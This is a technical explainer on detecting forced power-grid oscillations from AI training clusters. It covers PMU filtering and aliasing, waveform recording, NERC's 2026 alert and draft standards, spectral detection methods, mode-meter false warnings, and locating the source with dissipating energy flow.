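Suppose a data center's power fluctuates at 29.75 Hz because of badly set power electronics. A PMU reporting 30 frames per second would show an oscillation at |29.75 − 30| = 0.25 Hz, the same frequency as a four-second training iteration. Fluctuations at 30.25 or 59.75 Hz would also appear at 0.25 Hz, so the true frequency could not be determined from this PMU's data alone. A PMU reporting 60 frames per second at the same site would show the 29.75 Hz fluctuation at its true frequency and a real 0.25 Hz swing at 0.25 Hz,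 but it could not distinguish 29.75 from 30.25 Hz.

Most PMUs have filters meant to suppress such false signals, but these filters do not always work. In 2024, a 23 Hz oscillation at a Texas data center appeared in PMU data at about 7 Hz.

### How much of an oscillation the filters remove

A PMU calculates each phasor from a short stretch of waveform, called a window. It multiplies the samples by a 60 Hz reference wave and takes a weighted average. The averaging removes noise and harmonics, but it also weakens oscillations whose periods are short compared with the window. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the reported oscillation equals the true one multiplied by the averaging filter's response at Δ*f*.

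The standard includes a reference filter for each class. The P-class filter uses triangular weights over about two cycles of the 60 Hz wave, and to a close approximation its response is

*W*(Δ*f*) = [sin(πΔ*f*/60)/(πΔ*f*/60)]².

This filter removes less than 0.01% of an oscillation at 0.25 Hz, 2% at 5 Hz, 9% at 10 Hz and 32% at 20 Hz. A P-class PMU can therefore remain accurate well above its guaranteed 2 Hz. Aliasing is a danger because, by the same formula, the filter would let through about 40% of the 29.75 Hz fluctuation in the example above, whatever the reporting rate.

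The M-class reference filter uses a longer window than the P-class filter, about 19 cycles at 30 frames per second, 10 at 60 and 4 at 120. It stays accurate up to a higher frequency and then cuts off more steeply.

Chatterjee and colleagues also tested a commercial PMU. A real-time simulator generated waveforms with oscillations of known size, an amplifier raised them to the PMU's input voltage, and the PMU sent its phasors back to the simulator. The table combines these tests with the results for the M-class reference filter.

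| Oscillation (Hz) | Filter or device | Frames per second | Share of amplitude lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Commercial PMU, either class | 30 or 60 | Practically none |
| 8 | Commercial PMU, either class | 60 | 9% |
| 10 | M-class reference filter | 30 | Nearly 40% |
| 10 | M-class reference filter | 60 | About 10% |
| 10 | M-class reference filter | 120 | Almost none |
| 20 | M-class reference filter | 60 | About 80% |
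| 27 | Commercial PMU, P-class setting | 60 | 72% |
| 27 | Commercial PMU, M-class setting | 60 | Nearly all |

At 15 and 27 Hz, the commercial PMU lost more of the oscillation than the reference filters did, so the reference filters are not a worst case. The loss also depends on the PMU's settings. The Arbiter 1133A, a widely documented model, lets users choose among several windows. One window preserves oscillations almost fully up to 10 Hz, while most of the others weaken them noticeably above 2 Hz. Two identical devices at the same substation, with different window settings, could therefore report different amplitudes for the same 8 Hz oscillation.

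These losses can hide an oscillation from an automatic alarm. Chatterjee and colleagues simulated a load oscillating at 20 Hz with an amplitude of 4.8 MW and applied a detection rule that a Long Island utility has proposed for large loads. The rule takes the power's spectrum over one-second windows, averages the result over ten seconds and compares it with a threshold of 3.5 MW. The result crossed the threshold when they calculated power from the waveform, but when they used phasors, with a P-class filter at 120 frames per second, it leveled off below the threshold and never triggered the alarm.

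The result follows from the formula for the P-class filter, which keeps 68% of a 20 Hz oscillation and so reduces 4.8 MW to about 3.3 MW. Any 20 Hz oscillation between 3.5 and 5.1 MW would go unnoticed in the same way. When the team repeated the test at 1 Hz, the waveform and phasor data gave nearly the same amplitude. The test illustrates what would happen if someone substituted PMU data for the waveform data that the utility's rule requires, so it does not reveal a flaw in the rule.

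An engineer who knows a filter's response can recover an oscillation's true amplitude by dividing the reported amplitude by that response. Manufacturers usually keep their filters secret, but a laboratory can measure the response by feeding the PMU oscillations of known size. The correction works for an oscillation that has lost a third of its amplitude, but not for one that has almost disappeared into the noise.

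### Three ways to record waveforms

Point-on-wave recorders avoid the phasor filter by storing the voltage and current samples themselves, but the volume of data is difficult to manage. Chatterjee and colleagues compare three ways of handling it.

Triggered recording is the most common method. A digital fault recorder in a substation saves a short stretch of waveform when something abnormal happens, such as a sudden drop in voltage. This method works for short circuits and equipment failures, but a training cluster's power draw may cycle for weeks without crossing the trigger level. If an engineer lowers the level far enough to catch the cycling, the recorder may trigger all day. Most ordinary power quality meters cannot separate narrow frequency bands well enough to be a ready substitute.

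The second way is to stream every sample to a central server. In a pilot by Dominion Energy, a Virginia-based utility, 66 substations sent 16 samples per cycle and produced about 3.9 TB of data a day. Even over links of 1 gigabit per second, the transfer took several hours. Streaming keeps all the samples, so an investigator can later check for details that nobody thought to look for at the time.

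Monitoring one facility produces much less data than monitoring a whole network. Three voltages and three currents, sampled 16 times per cycle at four bytes per sample, produce about 2 GB a day before compression. A utility could store months of such data for a few dozen large data centers, even if it could not do so for every line it owns.

In the third approach, a computer in the substation analyzes the waveform continuously and sends out only the frequency, size and duration of any oscillation it finds. It can also store the waveform locally and send selected stretches later, along with the existing PMU data. Jenkins presents combining PMUs with waveform recorders as the practical approach, and several vendors already offer such systems.

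Processing measurements at the substation has two weaknesses for finding training clusters. First, someone must choose the frequency bands and window lengths in advance, and a one-second window that suits a 20 Hz oscillation is too short to cover a four-second training iteration. Second, if the summaries contain only amplitudes, they show which substation has the largest swing but not the relative timing of swings at different sites, which most methods of tracing a source need. A local archive solves this second problem only if the utility retrieves the waveforms before the computer overwrites them.

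PMU data are usually enough for the main training cycle, and recording waveforms adds little. Waveform recordings are useful for measuring the faster fluctuations and for checking that a slow oscillation in PMU data is not an alias.

### Where to measure

An instrument at the point of interconnection gives the clearest view of a data center. It measures the facility's voltage and current, and their product is the facility's power. Other customers' demand adds almost no noise because it does not flow through the meter. The estimated 66.7 MW swing of 100,000 H100s would dominate such a record, and an engineer could read off the iteration length and any changes in it, and see when the job stopped and restarted.

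This record shows only the facility's net power, so an on-site battery or generator can hide part of the computing load's swing. It also combines the power of any jobs that share the connection. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest adding instruments on the feeders inside the facility, where operators could notice an oscillation and adjust the workload before the oscillation spread to the grid. Feeder data could also separate computing load from cooling load, but the customer owns the equipment, so a grid operator would need the customer's permission to use the data.

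A swing in a facility's power does not prove that the facility is driving an oscillation, because many loads also draw oscillating power when the grid's voltage oscillates for some other reason. Data from other places on the grid help to settle the question. For example, if a congested network link slows training and the frequency of the cluster's power swings drops from 0.250 to 0.247 Hz, any oscillation that the cluster drives elsewhere on the grid must shift to 0.247 Hz too.

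PMUs on nearby transmission lines are the next best option. Power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it, apart from small losses, so if every line at the substation has a PMU, adding the flows gives the total demand of the customers there. If only one of two lines has a PMU, the measurements capture just part of the cluster's swing, mixed with power passing through to elsewhere. Such measurements can narrow the search to one substation or a small group, but several data centers may be connected there.

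A PMU that records only voltage is less sensitive, even close to the load. On a transmission grid, a power swing of Δ*P* shifts the local voltage angle by roughly Δ*P*/*S* radians, where *S* is the short-circuit strength, a measure of how well the grid keeps the voltage steady there. At a substation with a strength of 5,000 MVA, the 25 MW fundamental of the 100,000-GPU job would shift the angle by 0.005 radians, or 0.3 degrees. With a four-second cycle, the measured frequency would move by only about 0.001 Hz. Unless the oscillation frequency is near a grid resonance, the signal is even smaller at neighboring substations, because they share only part of the path between the load and the generators.

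Tie lines between regions are the cheapest places to monitor a whole interconnection, because a few PMUs there can detect oscillations from sources hundreds of miles away. This requires no prior list of suspected sites, and transmission operators already monitor many of these lines.

A tie-line measurement shows the grid's response, which depends on resonance and location as well as on the size of the source. An investigator with only tie-line data could detect a 0.25 Hz oscillation and track it for months, but could not identify the facility causing it. Tie-line data are therefore best for raising a first alarm, and data from the point of interconnection are best for confirming that a suspected facility is the source.

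### What NERC asks for at computing loads

Many points of interconnection may lack a suitable recorder. To address this, NERC included among the seven recommended actions in its Level 3 alert of May 4, 2026 a sixth action stating that transmission owners "should install and utilize dynamic fault recording devices" at computing loads. An owner can install its own recorder or arrange access to one the customer already has, and may consult the reliability coordinator about which facilities to choose.

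NERC asks for continuous recording at lower resolution and triggered recording at higher resolution. The continuous record is more useful for finding a training cycle. NERC leaves the sampling rate, storage period and trigger level to be chosen for each facility and refers owners to existing standards for guidance. A continuous record with 30 readings a second would fully cover inter-area frequencies, but one with a reading every few seconds would be of little use for them.

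The recorders are meant to show how computing loads behave during grid disturbances. Owners should supply the data when planners, reliability coordinators or NERC require it to analyze an event. This would help investigators after an oscillation had caused trouble, but it does not give control rooms a live feed to search for training clusters.

Installing recorders is voluntary, but by August 3 transmission owners had to state whether theirs already met the recommendation. Those that answered no had to state whether they planned to meet it and, if so, whether in 2026, 2027, 2028 or later. NERC will combine the answers into an anonymized report for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must approve any binding standard. NERC published the combined results of an earlier alert on large loads, but it does not appear to have released any for this one by early December 2026. There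 is therefore no public count of the computing loads that have gained a recorder since May.

In August, NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) opened draft binding standards for comment, including one on disturbance monitoring, CLO-003-1. It would apply to the owners of computing loads, whereas the alert addresses only grid companies. One requirement is a log of circuit-breaker operations, according to NERC slides published by the Texas grid operator, ERCOT (2026). The log would help explain a sudden loss of load, but it would not reveal a training cycle.

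NERC also narrowed the range of facilities it planned to regulate. The draft threshold in the May alert was 20 MW at 60 kV. Walton reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026) that the version that passed its final industry ballot in October covers loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. The chips at a site with 50,000 H100s draw about 35 MW at full power, and cooling and other equipment would bring the site's total close to 50 MW.

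According to a July order by FERC (2026), NERC had planned to file its first set of standards with the commission by December 31 and expected to propose more during 2027. It submitted the proposal in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

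## Detecting a sustained oscillation and deciding whether it is forced

To find a training cluster's cycle in PMU data, an operator must first distinguish a regular oscillation from random load changes, then decide whether an outside input or one of the grid's own modes is sustaining it. Control-room alarms detect large oscillations within seconds or minutes. Detecting weaker ones requires longer records, which help most when the oscillation's frequency is steady, but the frequency of a training job's cycle may vary.

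### Alarms based on band energy

A widely used detector measures how strongly a signal fluctuates within a range of frequencies. NERC's 2021 reference document describes how to set one up. Engineers first clean the data by removing values outside a plausible range, readings that have stopped changing, and samples that the PMU flagged as bad. They then divide the spectrum into four bands, because similar devices tend to cause oscillations at similar frequencies.

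| Band (Hz) | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| 0.01–0.15 | Turbine governors, plant controllers, and the automatic system that adjusts plants' output to match demand |
| 0.15–1 | Inter-area modes, and single plants swinging against the grid |
| 1–5 | Swings of a plant or within it, generator voltage controls, controls of direct-current lines |
| Above 5 | Twisting of turbine shafts, fast-acting controllers |

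A training iteration that repeats every four seconds causes an oscillation in the second band, and power dips 22 seconds apart cause one in the first. The band only suggests a cause. In October 2014, a second-band alarm in the Pacific Northwest was traced to a hydroelectric plant where surging water was making a turbine's output swing at 0.38 Hz. A computing cluster with a 2.6-second training iteration would have set off the same alarm.

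That alarm came from a detector that the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that runs much of the region's transmission grid, has used since 2013. *Implementation and Operating Experience with Oscillation Detection Application at Bonneville Power Administration* (Kosterev, Burns and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. A filter keeps only the fluctuations within one frequency band. The detector squares them, averages the squares over a short time and takes the square root, which gives the root-mean-square (RMS) energy in the signal's own units. If the background has an RMS value of *E*₀, a steady sine wave of amplitude *A* raises the total to √(*E*₀² + *A*²/2). The detector responds within 200 seconds in the slowest band, 12 seconds in the second and 6 seconds in the third. Because it measures all the energy in a band, it includes any harmonics there and still works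 if the oscillation's frequency changes.

Engineers next learn the normal level from at least three months of archived data. NERC's example criteria for finding oscillations in the archive are a frequency of at least 0.1 Hz, a duration of at least one minute and an energy above three standard deviations. For live monitoring, NERC suggests a first alarm at three standard deviations above the mean background energy and a more severe one at four.

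Three standard deviations is a low limit for continuous monitoring. If the energy followed a normal distribution and took an independent value every 12 seconds, each signal would cross the limit by chance about ten times a day. Operators therefore also require the energy to stay above the limit for a minimum time, such as the 60 or 120 seconds used by Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the central United States. *A Statistics-Based Threshold for the RMS-Energy Oscillation Detector* (Follum, Holzer and Etingov, 2021) instead derives the limit from a chosen probability of false alarm, which also makes it easier for neighboring operators to set consistent alarms.

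Band energy can rise without any oscillation. An early version of BPA's slowest filter raised false alarms whenever the power on the Pacific DC Intertie ramped up or down. In May 2016, irregular steps in one plant's output triggered an alarm in the same band. A training job that repeatedly pauses and restarts could also trigger one.

The baseline can hide a cluster that was already running when the data was recorded. Suppose the background on a line is 2 MW RMS and a cluster adds a sine wave with an amplitude of 5 MW. If the cluster trains throughout the three months, the engineers will record about 4 MW RMS as normal, and the alarm won't trigger until a larger oscillation occurs. They can avoid this by using data from before the site was connected, or by comparing the level at each frequency with the levels at neighboring frequencies instead of with past data.

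### Finding weaker oscillations in longer records

The periodogram makes that second comparison possible. It measures how much power a record of *N* samples contains at each frequency:

*I*(*f*) = |Σ *x*ₙ·e^(−2πi*fn*/*f*ₛ)|² / *N*,

where *x*ₙ is the *n*th sample and *f*ₛ is the sampling rate. A steady sine wave of amplitude *A* contributes *A*²*N*/4 at its own frequency, because every cycle adds to the sum in the same direction. White noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies, contributes its variance σ² on average, however long the record is. The oscillation's peak is therefore *A*²*N*/(4σ²) times the mean noise level, and it grows in proportion to the length of the record.

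An oscillation with an amplitude of 1 MW, in white noise with a standard deviation of 10 MW, would be invisible in a plot of power against time. At 30 samples a second, one minute of data (1,800 samples) gives a peak in the periodogram 4.5 times the mean noise level, and ten minutes gives a peak 45 times that level.

Noise alone also produces peaks. At any one frequency, the chance that noise exceeds *k* times its mean is e^(−*k*). A one-minute record has 900 separate frequencies, so keeping the total chance of a false alarm at 0.1% requires a threshold of ln(900/0.001), or about 14 times the mean noise. A ten-minute record has 9,000 frequencies and needs a threshold of about 16 times the mean. The 1 MW oscillation would cross the one-minute threshold only about 2% of the time but would almost certainly cross the ten-minute one. *Does Synchrophasor Attenuation Preclude Detection of High-Frequency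 Oscillations?* (Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues, 2026) gives the periodogram distribution used in this calculation.

Detection time depends on the size of the signal. This table uses the same formulas to give the record length a detector needs for a roughly even chance of finding the oscillation in the same noise.

| Amplitude (MW) | Record needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45 seconds |
| 1 | 3.3 minutes |
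| 0.5 | 15 minutes |
| 0.25 | 64 minutes |

An oscillation in this noise would need an amplitude of about 3.6 MW to reach NERC's first alarm level on an RMS detector that averages over 12 seconds in the 0.15–1 Hz band. This detector is faster than a ten-minute periodogram but less sensitive, because it collects noise from the whole band, while the periodogram separates frequencies only 0.0017 Hz apart.

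Mishra and colleagues found a similar gap in simulated PMU data. An RMS detector covering 1 to 15 Hz detected an 8 Hz oscillation less than 20% of the time, while a periodogram of the same 60-second records detected it almost every time. PMU filters weaken fast oscillations, but they hardly affect the periodogram's performance because they weaken the noise at the same frequency equally, except at frequencies they remove completely. All the simulated noise passed through the PMU's filter with the oscillation, so the result doesn't cover errors introduced after the filter.

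Coherence methods measure a signal's regularity instead of its power. In self-coherence, the software compares stretches of a signal with stretches from several seconds later. If the phase difference at some frequency stays the same throughout the record, the coherence there is close to 1. Noise has no fixed phase difference, so its coherence is low. *A Survey on Forced Oscillations in Power System* (Ghorbaniparvar, 2016) shows a simulated 8 Hz oscillation that this method detected with about 40 seconds of data and a 6-second delay. That delay is too short for detecting forced inter-area oscillations, though. A 0.25 Hz mode with 5% damping keeps over 60% of its amplitude after six seconds, so the grid's own response would look regular too.

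In *Forced Oscillation Detection and Analysis with the DISAT Application*, Follum and Tuffner (2016) implemented both methods in software and tested it on BPA data. The periodogram method detected very small oscillations with few false alarms but needed several minutes of data, which made the start and end times less precise. The coherence method worked on shorter windows and showed those times more clearly, but missed the smallest oscillations. In one case, the periodogram method reported the same oscillation five times within an hour. The full results showed that the oscillation had continued throughout but sometimes dipped below the threshold, so gaps between alarms are poor evidence that a training job has paused.

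Bad data can also look like an oscillation. In one case, a data filter failed and two groups of missing samples within a minute caused a false detection. Follum and Tuffner discard any channel with corrupt samples rather than fill the gaps, because repaired data can also cause false detections.

Measuring in several places makes an oscillation easier to detect, because the same oscillation appears in every measurement while much of the noise differs. *A Multi-Channel Method for Detecting Periodic Forced Oscillations in Power Systems* adds up scaled periodograms from many PMU channels and adjusts the threshold for the noise they share. *Detection of Periodic Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Incorporating Harmonic Information* (2019) also counts the power at an oscillation's harmonics, which catches more oscillations at the same false-alarm rate. This suits training loads, because a load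 that switches between high and low power can have strong harmonics. For a square wave that spends 80% of each cycle at high power, the first three harmonics, including the fundamental, together carry almost twice the power of the fundamental alone.

*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) presents a detector designed specifically for AI loads. It looks for a training job spread across several sites by measuring how closely the power at *N* data-center substations moves together. Its index is the largest eigenvalue of the substations' covariance matrix divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The index has a baseline of 1/*N* for independent substations and reaches 1 when all of them move in step. The detector needs no labeled examples of AI loads, but hot weather or a shared daily pattern could also raise the index, and SCADA readings are too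 infrequent to show a four-second training iteration.

### Uneven noise and unsteady iterations

Real grid noise is stronger at low frequencies, where training iterations repeat, and it has broad peaks at the grid's modes. If all 10 MW of noise in the example lay below 1 Hz instead of spreading up to 15 Hz, it would be 15 times as dense there. Detecting the 1 MW oscillation would then take about an hour instead of 3.3 minutes.

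A single threshold for all frequencies would also raise constant false alarms at the modes. In *Detection of Periodic Forced Oscillations in Power Systems* (2016), Follum and Pierre use a threshold that varies with frequency to follow the noise. An operator needs a good estimate of the normal spectrum to set this threshold. In *Detection of Periodic Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Using Multitaper Approach*, Khan and Pierre avoid this requirement with a test that uses only the measurements being tested.

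Resonance gives limited help with detection, because a mode that amplifies a cluster's power swing also amplifies random load changes at the same frequency. If most of the noise on a line reaches it through that mode, the oscillation grows without standing out any more from the noise.

The 45-fold peak also requires a perfectly regular cycle. With the 10% variation in iteration length that Ko and Zhu assumed, a 0.25 Hz line would be about 0.016 Hz wide, and the peak would be about twice the noise level after one minute and only three times after ten. With 1% variation, the line would be a hundred times narrower, and the peak would keep rising relative to the noise for more than an hour of recording. Slow drift has a similar effect. A job whose pace changes by 1% over a day moves a 0.25 Hz line by 0.0025 Hz, which is more than the resolution of a ten-minute periodogram.

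An analyst can still detect an unsteady cycle by averaging the periodograms of many short segments. Averaging 60 one-minute segments from an hour of data reduces the random variation of the noise to about 13% of its mean, so a peak that triples the average power is obvious. But the peak is broad and looks like that of a natural mode.

### Tests for a forced oscillation

Harmonics are the clearest sign of a forced oscillation, because inter-area modes do not produce them, according to NERC. In one recorded event, a forced oscillation at 0.28 Hz came with sharp peaks at 0.56, 0.84 and 1.12 Hz. Training loads should have strong harmonics at the point of interconnection, but resonance can hide them elsewhere. Suppose a cluster that spends 80% of each four-second iteration computing drives a 0.25 Hz mode with 5% damping. The second harmonic of the load is about 80% as large as the fundamental,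 but in the rotor-angle swing of that mode it is less than 3% as large. The absence of harmonics on a distant line therefore doesn't rule out a forced oscillation.

The width of the spectral line is the next thing to check. A perfectly regular input produces a line as narrow as the record length allows, 0.0017 Hz for ten minutes, while a 0.25 Hz mode with 5% damping has a peak 0.025 Hz wide. A one-minute record can hardly distinguish them. Even with a long record, a cluster with 10% variation in iteration length produces a line as wide as the peak of a mode with about 3% damping. Changes in frequency over time may then be more useful than width. A mode's frequency depends on the state of the grid, while a training cycle's depends on the job, so a sudden shift in frequency with no change in the grid suggests an outside input.

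Forced and natural oscillations also start and end differently. A new forced oscillation grows for some seconds and then levels off, whereas a natural one usually jumps when something disturbs the grid and then decays. An unstable mode keeps growing until equipment limits stop it or equipment trips. When a training job that is forcing an oscillation pauses, the oscillation should decay at a rate set by the mode's true damping, so the operator can measure that damping separately.

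However, neither growth nor wide extent proves instability. The Florida oscillation of 2019 was certainly forced, yet a voltage swing grew from 3 kV to 7 kV during it, according to NERC's *Oscillation Analysis Informational Webinar* (2019), which lists the reason as unknown. NERC's *Forced Oscillation Monitoring & Mitigation* (2017) describes a 0.27 Hz oscillation at a nuclear plant in 2016 that was visible from New York to Florida for more than half an hour.

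Operators also consider the state of the grid before the oscillation began. Natural oscillations that fail to die away usually follow heavy power transfers, several equipment outages or a gradual fall in damping, whereas forced ones often begin when nothing else is wrong. NERC offers this as a guide, with exceptions for both types. A computing cluster could start a job that forces an oscillation while the grid is already under stress.

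A method by Xie and Trudnowski is meant to automate the decision. It compares the ratio of the oscillation's power at two places with the ratio of noise power at the same places. For a natural oscillation, the two ratios should match because the mode shape sets both. Ghorbaniparvar tested the method on a small simulated grid. It correctly identified a forced oscillation at 2 Hz, away from the grid's modes, where the ratio was 2,123 during the oscillation and 3.2 otherwise. It wrongly labeled two other forced oscillations as natural because their frequencies matched modes and the grid responded in those modes' shapes. It correctly labeled a natural oscillation, but that result is doubtful because the two ratios, 0.0017 and 0.25, differed by a factor of about 150.

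Tang and Wang (2019), in *A Periodogram-Based Method to Identify Forced and Natural Oscillations Using PMUs*, fit the shape of the whole spectrum to separate forced oscillations from limit cycles, which the grid sustains by itself at an amplitude set by its nonlinear behavior. Noise makes a limit cycle's timing drift, which widens its spectral peak, whereas a forced oscillation keeps the timing of its external source. The method correctly classified one simulated case of each kind, including a cyclic load at 0.15 Hz close to a 0.12 Hz mode, even though both peaks were too blurred to judge by width. But it assumes that the source of a forced oscillation is perfectly periodic. A training job with uneven iterations is not, so its peak widens in much the same way as a limit cycle's.

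### Why mode meters give false warnings

The remaining test is the damping ratio, which operators track with software known as a mode meter. The meter estimates damping from the grid's response to random load changes. One method measures the width of the mode's spectral peak between the two points where its power is half the maximum. If those points are at *f*₁ and *f*₂ and the peak is at *f*ₘ, then

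ζ = (*f*₂ − *f*₁)/(2*f*ₘ).

A 0.25 Hz mode with 5% damping has half-power points 0.025 Hz apart. If a regular training cycle adds a tall, narrow spectral line at the same frequency, the half-power points move onto that line. In a ten-minute record they could be 0.0017 Hz apart, which would give a damping estimate of 0.3% even though the mode itself had not changed.

Other mode meters produce the same error for a different reason. They fit the data to a model made of a few damped oscillations driven by noise. A steady sine wave never dies away, so the model can reproduce it only with a damping ratio close to zero.

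In *Effects of Forced Oscillations in Power System Damping Estimation*, Vanfretti, Bengtsson and colleagues tested both kinds of meter on a simulated Brazilian grid whose 0.83 Hz mode had 6.9% damping. Without a forced oscillation, the estimates were 6.9% and 6.7%. A forced oscillation at 0.83 Hz lowered both estimates. One at 1 Hz raised them, because the meters merged the two nearby peaks into one broad peak. A computing cluster whose load cycles near a mode's frequency, but not exactly at it, could therefore hide a real loss of damping.

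False warnings matter because operators act on damping estimates. SPP's software alerts its staff when a mode's damping falls below 3%, and forced oscillations can push the estimate to between 0% and 3%. An operator who believes a mode is becoming unstable may reduce power transfers between regions. This can shrink the oscillation by improving the mode's damping, but the load keeps driving it. Dominion at first mistook a data center's power cycle of about 0.40 Hz for a stability problem, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026).

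Some operators use the bias. Peak Reliability, the West's former reliability coordinator, treated near-zero damping as a sign of a sustained oscillation of either kind and detected hundreds of events this way. SPP looks for low damping together with high energy, a combination that shows an oscillation involves a particular mode. Neither check shows whether the mode is unstable or is responding to an outside input.

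Software that estimates modes and forced oscillations at the same time can sometimes show whether an oscillation is forced. In the Florida event, NERC found a forced oscillation at 0.25 Hz and a separate, well-damped mode at 0.236 Hz. Finding both is strong evidence of an outside input, but separating two frequencies that close requires more than a minute of data and a fairly steady source. A cluster whose iteration length varied by 10% would spread its spectral line across most of the gap between them.

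## Tracing the source with dissipating energy flow

Once an operator has decided that an oscillation is forced, looking for the largest swing is not a reliable way to find the source, because resonance can make the swing at a distant site larger than the one at the source. *Oscillation Source Locating Tool at ISO New England* (Maslennikov and Litvinov, 2017) gives an example from a simulated 179-bus Western grid. One generator forces an oscillation at 0.86 Hz, close to the frequency of a natural mode. The power swings at three other places reach 216%, 220% and 275% of the swing at that generator, so ranking sites by amplitude would put all three ahead of the source.

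The dissipating energy flow (DEF) method follows energy instead of amplitude. In the row of weights and springs, a hand that keeps pushing one weight supplies energy in every cycle, and friction removes energy along the whole row. A distant weight may swing further than the one being pushed, but on average energy still flows through the springs away from the hand. Someone who knew the direction of flow in each spring could follow it back to the hand.

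### The energy formula

A spring passes on energy equal to force times distance moved. On a transmission line, the power deviation plays the part of the force and the change in voltage angle plays the part of the distance. For a line from bus *i* to bus *j*, with a PMU at bus *i*, the energy that has flowed since the start of the analysis is

*W* = ∫(Δ*P* dΔ*θ* + Δ*Q* d ln *V*).

Δ*P* is the real power flowing out of bus *i* into the line, minus its average, in megawatts. Δ*Q* is the same deviation for reactive power, the part of the flow that does no net work and mainly affects voltage. Δ*θ* is the deviation of the voltage angle at bus *i*, in radians. *V* is the voltage magnitude at bus *i*, and d ln *V* is a small relative change in it. All four quantities include only fluctuations at the oscillation's frequency.

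*Using Passivity Theory to Interpret the Dissipating Energy Flow Method* (Chevalier, Vorobev and colleagues, 2018) starts from a more compact form, in which *W* is the integral of the imaginary part of *I*\* d*V*, where *I*\* is the complex conjugate of the current and *V* is the complex voltage. The formula above follows from writing the voltage as *V*e^(j*θ*), with *V* now its magnitude. The conjugate current is then (*P* + j*Q*)/(*V*e^(j*θ*)), and a small change in voltage is (d*V* + j*V*d*θ*)e^(j*θ*). Their product is (*P* + j*Q*)(d*V*/*V* + j d*θ*), and its imaginary part is *P*d*θ* + *Q*d*V*/*V*.

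If *W* rises over time, energy is flowing from bus *i* toward bus *j*, and the source is on the side of bus *i*. If *W* falls, the source is on the side of bus *j*. Chevalier and his coauthors give *W* the opposite sign because they count current as positive when it flows into a component.

Tracing works because the grid conserves this energy. The flows into a bus equal the flows out, and on a line without resistance, the energy that enters at one end leaves at the other. A load that draws constant power neither supplies nor absorbs this energy, while a generator with positive damping absorbs it. In a grid made only of such parts, all the energy must come from the source of the oscillation.

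### From PMU data to a map of energy flow

The first step is to choose a time window in which the oscillation is well above the noise and fairly steady in amplitude. At 0.25 Hz, a one-minute window holds 15 cycles.

Next, the software finds the oscillation's frequency in the spectrum and removes everything outside a band around it. ISO New England (ISO-NE) uses a band that extends 10% on either side, so for a 0.25 Hz oscillation it keeps 0.225 to 0.275 Hz (Maslennikov, Luo and colleagues, 2017, *Online Oscillation Management at ISO New England*). The filter must delay every quantity equally, because the result depends on their relative timing. *Non-Stationary Power System Forced Oscillation Analysis using Synchrosqueezing Transform* (Gill Estevez, Marchi and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual solution, which is to run the filter forward through the record and then backward so that the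 delays cancel. The filter distorts the ends of the record, so ISO-NE uses only the middle.

The software then calculates *W* for each transmission line that has a PMU. *W* fluctuates within each cycle but rises or falls steadily overall, so the software fits a straight line to it. The slope of the fit is the DE coefficient, the average rate at which oscillation energy flows through the transmission line.

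In the last step, the software draws these rates as arrows on a diagram of the grid, and an engineer or a pattern-recognition program traces them back toward the source. An engineer can read the arrows like ordinary power flows, which run from source to sink.

### A line feeding a data center

For a steady sine wave, the integral reduces to a short formula. Follum, in *Statistical Evaluation of New Estimators used in Forced Oscillation Source Localization*, shows that over a whole number of cycles the average rate is

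DE = ½·*A*_P·*A*_Ω·cos(φ_P − φ_Ω) + ½·*A*_Q·*A*_U·ω·sin(φ_Q − φ_U).

Each *A* is an amplitude and each φ is a phase. The subscripts stand for real power (P), grid frequency in radians per second (Ω), reactive power (Q) and the logarithm of the voltage (U). ω is 2π times the oscillation's frequency.

Suppose a PMU at a data center's point of interconnection records a power swing with an amplitude of 20 MW and a frequency swing with an amplitude of 2 mHz, 60° out of phase. The frequency amplitude is 2π × 0.002 = 0.0126 radians per second, and the phase factor is cos 60° = 0.5. The first term is ½ × 20 × 0.0126 × 0.5, or about 0.063 MW·rad/s, so *W* changes by 3.8 MW·rad over a minute. Dividing the rate by the grid's nominal frequency of 377 radians per second converts it to ordinary power, about 170 watts, which is far less than the 20 MW swing.

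The reactive term is usually smaller in a case like this. If reactive power swung by 5 MVAr and voltage by 0.1% at 0.25 Hz, the term could add or subtract at most 0.004 MW·rad/s.

The sign of the rate shows whether the data center is a source or a sink of oscillation energy. With power counted as positive when it flows from the site to the grid, a rate of +0.063 means that the site supplies oscillation energy. Its consumption tends to be low when the grid's frequency is high, and high when the frequency is low, which pushes the generators' speed further from normal. If the phase difference were 120° instead of 60°, the rate would be −0.063. Consumption would then tend to rise and fall with frequency, which opposes the swing, and the site would be absorbing energy from an oscillation driven elsewhere. The site's power would swing by 20 MW in both cases, so amplitude alone could not distinguish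 them.

The method identifies the source most reliably near resonance, where amplitude is most misleading. In a grid with a single 0.25 Hz mode and 5% damping, the phase factor at the source would be 1 for forcing at 0.25 Hz but only 0.1 at 0.40 Hz, where power and frequency are 84° apart. An error of about 6° in the measured phase difference, or about 40 milliseconds, would then be enough to reverse the sign of the calculated energy flow. Such errors are a practical concern because PMUs from different manufacturers calculate frequency differently. Follum avoids the problem by calculating frequency from successive voltage angles.

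DEF finds the sites that sustain an oscillation, and these may not include every site with a training cycle. For example, a large and a small cluster may cycle independently at the same frequency, with the large one driving an oscillation and the small one timed so that it opposes the frequency swing. The small cluster then has a negative rate because it damps the oscillation.

### ISO New England's system

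ISO-NE has analyzed every oscillation alarm automatically since September 2017. Its method adds the processing needed for real PMU data to an energy function that Chen, Min and Hu published in 2013. A commercial program, PhasorPoint, monitors the PMU data and raises the alarms. Each alarm starts ISO-NE's Oscillation Source Locating (OSL) application, which selects the window, calculates the energy flows and looks for a pattern that matches a particular area, substation or generator. It then emails the result and a diagram of the flows to engineers and control-room staff.

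OSL also checks whether the alarm is real. In one false alarm, a PMU's current angle had frozen while the grid was slightly off its nominal frequency, so the power calculated from that angle appeared to oscillate. Equipment trips can cause false alarms too.

ISO-NE first uses PMUs on the tie lines to neighboring regions to check whether the source is inside New England. If dissipating energy is flowing in from New York, ISO-NE can only alert its neighbors. If the source is inside, ISO-NE then follows the flows on internal lines toward a substation, a plant and, where PMUs allow, a single generator.

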